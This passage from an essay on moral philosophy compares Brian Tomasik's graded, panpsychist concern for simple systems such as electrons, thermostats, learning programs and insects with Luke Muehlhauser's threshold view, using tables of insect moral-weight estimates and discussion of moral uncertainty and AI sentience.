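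Muehlhauser replied that an electron isn't furniture, even slightly. He also imagined someone fond of contemporary Ukrainian brutalist architecture. Nobody would tell this person that sea slugs are contemporary Ukrainian brutalism to a tiny degree and he should therefore be a little fond of them too. Muehlhauser said Tomasik's view of consciousness was just one uninformative case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

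Tomasik agreed that people don't normally talk this way, but said that tiny degrees of fit matter to anyone who wants as much of something as possible. Suppose an agent that wants to maximise the number of tables must choose between one ordinary table and an unimaginably large number of electrons. It has to decide whether an electron counts as a table to degree zero or to some tiny degree. People who simply like tables never face this choice, but people who want to reduce total suffering might, because there are about 10⁸⁰ electrons in the universe.

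This explains why the question matters to Tomasik, but it doesn't show that the answer is above zero. A finite distance doesn't imply that the corresponding degree is positive. For example, crowdedness comes in degrees and has no exact threshold, but an empty room isn't crowded at all.

The same point applies to an argument in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*. Tomasik says that if we take away a human brain's capacities one by one, we eventually reach something almost as unimportant as a rock, and consciousness doesn't seem to disappear at any single step. He concludes that the brain's value must combine many smaller values. He borrows Carl Shulman's phrase "bells and whistles" for the features that make a simple algorithm seem more like a mind. But value could decline gradually and still reach zero long before the brain is as simple as a rock.

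How much a simple system matters depends heavily on whether we add or multiply the scores for its features. Tomasik sketches a scoring rule, whose figures he doesn't defend, that gives 2 points for being human, 0.7 for having eyes, 0.5 for being able to scream, 1.5 for having desires, 1 for intelligence and 0.3 for reinforcement learning. A person with all six features scores 6. A program that only does reinforcement learning scores 0.3, so twenty such programs would match a person. If we multiplied the scores for desires and learning instead, a system with only one of them would get nothing from either. Tomasik allows that features may interact, and Muehlhauser in effect holds that the important ones multiply.

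According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Tomasik might still reach much the same practical conclusions as Muehlhauser if his moral weights fell steeply enough as systems got simpler and he ignored any weights below some tiny cut-off. But someone has to choose that cut-off, and if a whole population of simple systems lies just above it, raising it slightly would remove all of them from the total.

### A thermostat, a learning program and an insect

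The threshold below which a system warrants zero concern could be, for example, an amount of complexity or a set of capacities. The table applies both versions of the threshold view, along with Tomasik's view, to three simple systems.

| View | Thermostat | Small Q-learning program | Insect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded concern with no lower limit | Almost none | A little | Considerably more |
| Threshold of complexity | None | None | Some, if the threshold is low enough |
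| Threshold of capacities | None | None, unless learning from reward is enough | Depends on how its brain works |

Chalmers suggested in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that even a thermostat, which registers the temperature and acts to change it, may have experiences. Integrated information theory assigns slightly more than zero consciousness to things as simple as a hydrogen ion. Tomasik was fairly sure that he cared about a thermostat extremely little, if at all. Chandaria and colleagues note that even a conscious system might not be a moral patient if none of its experiences felt good or bad. They also report the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument that suffering has several necessary conditions, so we could prevent artificial suffering by reliably leaving out any one of them.

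The learning program is a harder case because it has something like valence, in the sense that it comes to avoid whatever leads to low rewards. Tomasik felt a low but non-zero concern for vast numbers of such programs, but added that he might later decide they didn't matter at all without more features. A complexity threshold would easily exclude a program with forty stored numbers, but it could include the wrong things. Muehlhauser, for example, said he wouldn't care about a giant lookup table that approximated a brain's behaviour, even if it used far more computation than the brain. A list of capacities avoids that problem, but it has to describe them in enough detail to exclude a function that is merely named ImagineTakingAction.

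Insects are the most important case in practice. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) notes that debate about animal sentience began with mammals and has widened to arthropods, the group that includes insects. Tomasik once guessed that an insect might be within a factor of 150 of a human, though he said he was making up the number. In the 2016 conversation, he suggested comparing neuron counts, or their square roots, as a rough guide. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion.

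| Way of estimating an insect's value | Value compared with a human | All insects compared with all humans |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik's invented factor | 1/150 | About 7 million times as much |
| Square root of the number of neurons | About 1/300 | About 3 million times as much |
| Number of neurons | 1/86,000 | About 12,000 times as much |

Many insects have fewer neurons than a honeybee, but correcting for this would have to reduce the last figure 12,000-fold before humans mattered as much as insects in total. If insects count at all, the exact method hardly affects whether they outweigh us. Muehlhauser's view makes a much bigger difference, because he would need to understand better what an insect's brain does before deciding whether to care about the insect.

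Any cut-off among animals is awkward to defend. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which discusses whether AI systems could be persons with rights and responsibilities, grants that we might confidently exclude a system no more sentient than a shrimp, but asks whether we could exclude one as sentient as a lobster. We could instead have several cut-offs. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) distinguishes weight-based gradation, in which all moral patients get the same protections but some count for less, from content-based gradation, in which different levels of status bring different protections. It combines the two in a proposal for AI systems whose consciousness is uncertain. Extended to animals, content-based gradation might protect an insect from needless injury without giving it all the protections of a dog. Adding up small claims would also matter less, because a billion small claims to one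 sort of protection don't amount to a claim to another.

The choice between thresholds and graded concern also affects how we should build things. *Position* (2025), a paper about AI systems made of many language-model agents, argues that dividing a large system into small agents could reduce machine suffering, because it would make sentience less likely to emerge in any of them. This works if there is a threshold and every agent stays below it. On a graded view, it depends on k. If we divide one system into a thousand equal parts, each with a thousandth of its complexity, the total value changes by a factor of

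1,000 × (1/1,000)ᵏ.

With k = 2, total suffering falls to a thousandth of what it was. With k = 1, it stays the same. With k = 0.5 (taking square roots), it becomes about 32 times as great.

### Vast numbers and tiny values

The researcher Anders Sandberg reacted to Tomasik's essay on physics with "Somebody think of the electrons!" Many people would say that a moral theory must be mistaken if it gives electrons priority over people. Tomasik responds on Reducing Suffering that he feels slight sympathy for a water droplet because, like him, it is a collection of molecules that responds to its surroundings. He adds that people have repeatedly extended their moral concern to groups they used to ignore.

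The history gives us reason to distrust our sense of absurdity, but no evidence that electrons suffer. Tomasik says that electrons crudely "avoid" each other, as an animal avoids pain. He admits that forces of attraction may not differ morally from forces of repulsion, and that any net force might indicate dissatisfaction. If an electron would look dissatisfied whichever way it moved, we can't learn much about its welfare from its movements. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding accepts that we can't definitively rule out suffering in bacteria or the simplest physical processes, and that common sense is a poor guide here, but he doubts that suffering is so widespread.

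Even if atoms dominate the total, they needn't dominate our decisions, which depend on how our options differ. Moving a hen out of a cage doesn't change the number of atoms. Tomasik notes that if sentience in physics were tied to energy, we might not be able to change the amount, because energy is conserved. If it depended on temperature instead, heating a barn would change the amount. But the air in a 1,000-cubic-metre barn contains only about 2.5 × 10²⁸ molecules. At 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person each, together they would count for 2.5 × 10⁻⁴² of a person. Tomasik's invented figure for a chicken is a quarter of a person, so each molecule would have to count for 10⁻²⁹ of a person to match one hen.

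Physics is harder to ignore in decisions about the very distant future. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik generously supposes that intelligent computation could last 10²⁰⁰ years. He compares this with the estimated 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶ years it would take quantum fluctuations to produce a new big bang. If empty space keeps fluctuating for that long, the fluctuations outweigh everything that people and animals will ever feel, unless we give them almost exactly zero value. He acknowledges that the physics may be wrong. In 2014, Sean Carroll and colleagues proposed that such fluctuations don't occur once space settles into a quiet state.

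A threshold doesn't solve this problem by itself, because nobody can be certain where it lies. Someone who is almost sure that fluctuations feel nothing still gives a tiny probability to the alternative, and multiplying that probability by a large enough number of fluctuations gives a large result. Tomasik points out that one can invent any number of wagers like this, in which some remote possibility outweighs everything else. He thinks we should never take them at face value, since our views are likely to change as we learn more. He takes concern for physics more seriously than most such wagers only because it seems to follow from other things he believes.

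His other reply concerns the units. Suppose we give a probability of one half to each of two views, one on which an atom has 10⁻⁶⁰ of a person's value and one on which it has 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

| Unit | Expected value of 10⁸⁰ atoms | Expected value of 10¹⁰ people |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| One atom | 10⁸⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁰⁹ |

In a version of the two-envelopes paradox, atoms matter more than people if we measure moral value in people, but less if we measure it in atoms. Tomasik thinks panpsychism is an attitude we may take towards physical processes, not a factual claim, so he sees no objective exchange rate that would tell us which unit to use. A realist could answer that we know what our own pain is like on either view, which makes a person the natural unit. But using that unit would favour the atoms, so the reply helps Tomasik more than the realist.

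In practice, Tomasik divides his efforts. He suggests on Reducing Suffering that one might devote 10 per cent of one's resources to clear cases such as the suffering of higher animals, 25 per cent to insects and similar creatures, 40 per cent to digital minds in the far future, and 25 per cent to the most speculative possibilities, including physics. The idea comes from Bostrom and Toby Ord's proposal to treat moral uncertainty like a parliament, in which each view has some influence and none controls everything. This prevents all the resources from going to electrons, but it doesn't follow from the sum, which would give nearly everything to whichever group had the largest total that we could affect. It also leaves less for the clear cases because, as Tomasik says, we have a fixed amount of caring to give, and whatever we give to abstract algorithms is unavailable for animals being eaten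 alive.

Anyone who spent money on physics would have to know what to change. One common response is that the expected effects of our actions on atoms cancel out, since we have no idea what would make an atom better or worse off. Tomasik considers this too quick, because a little more thought might reveal an imbalance, and because people may stop looking for one when they don't want to find it. But he thinks happiness is about as likely to outweigh suffering in physics as the reverse, at least as a typical person would judge it. He is therefore unsure whether people who mainly want to reduce suffering should promote concern for physics, because those they persuaded might conclude that atoms are happy on balance and try to make more of them.
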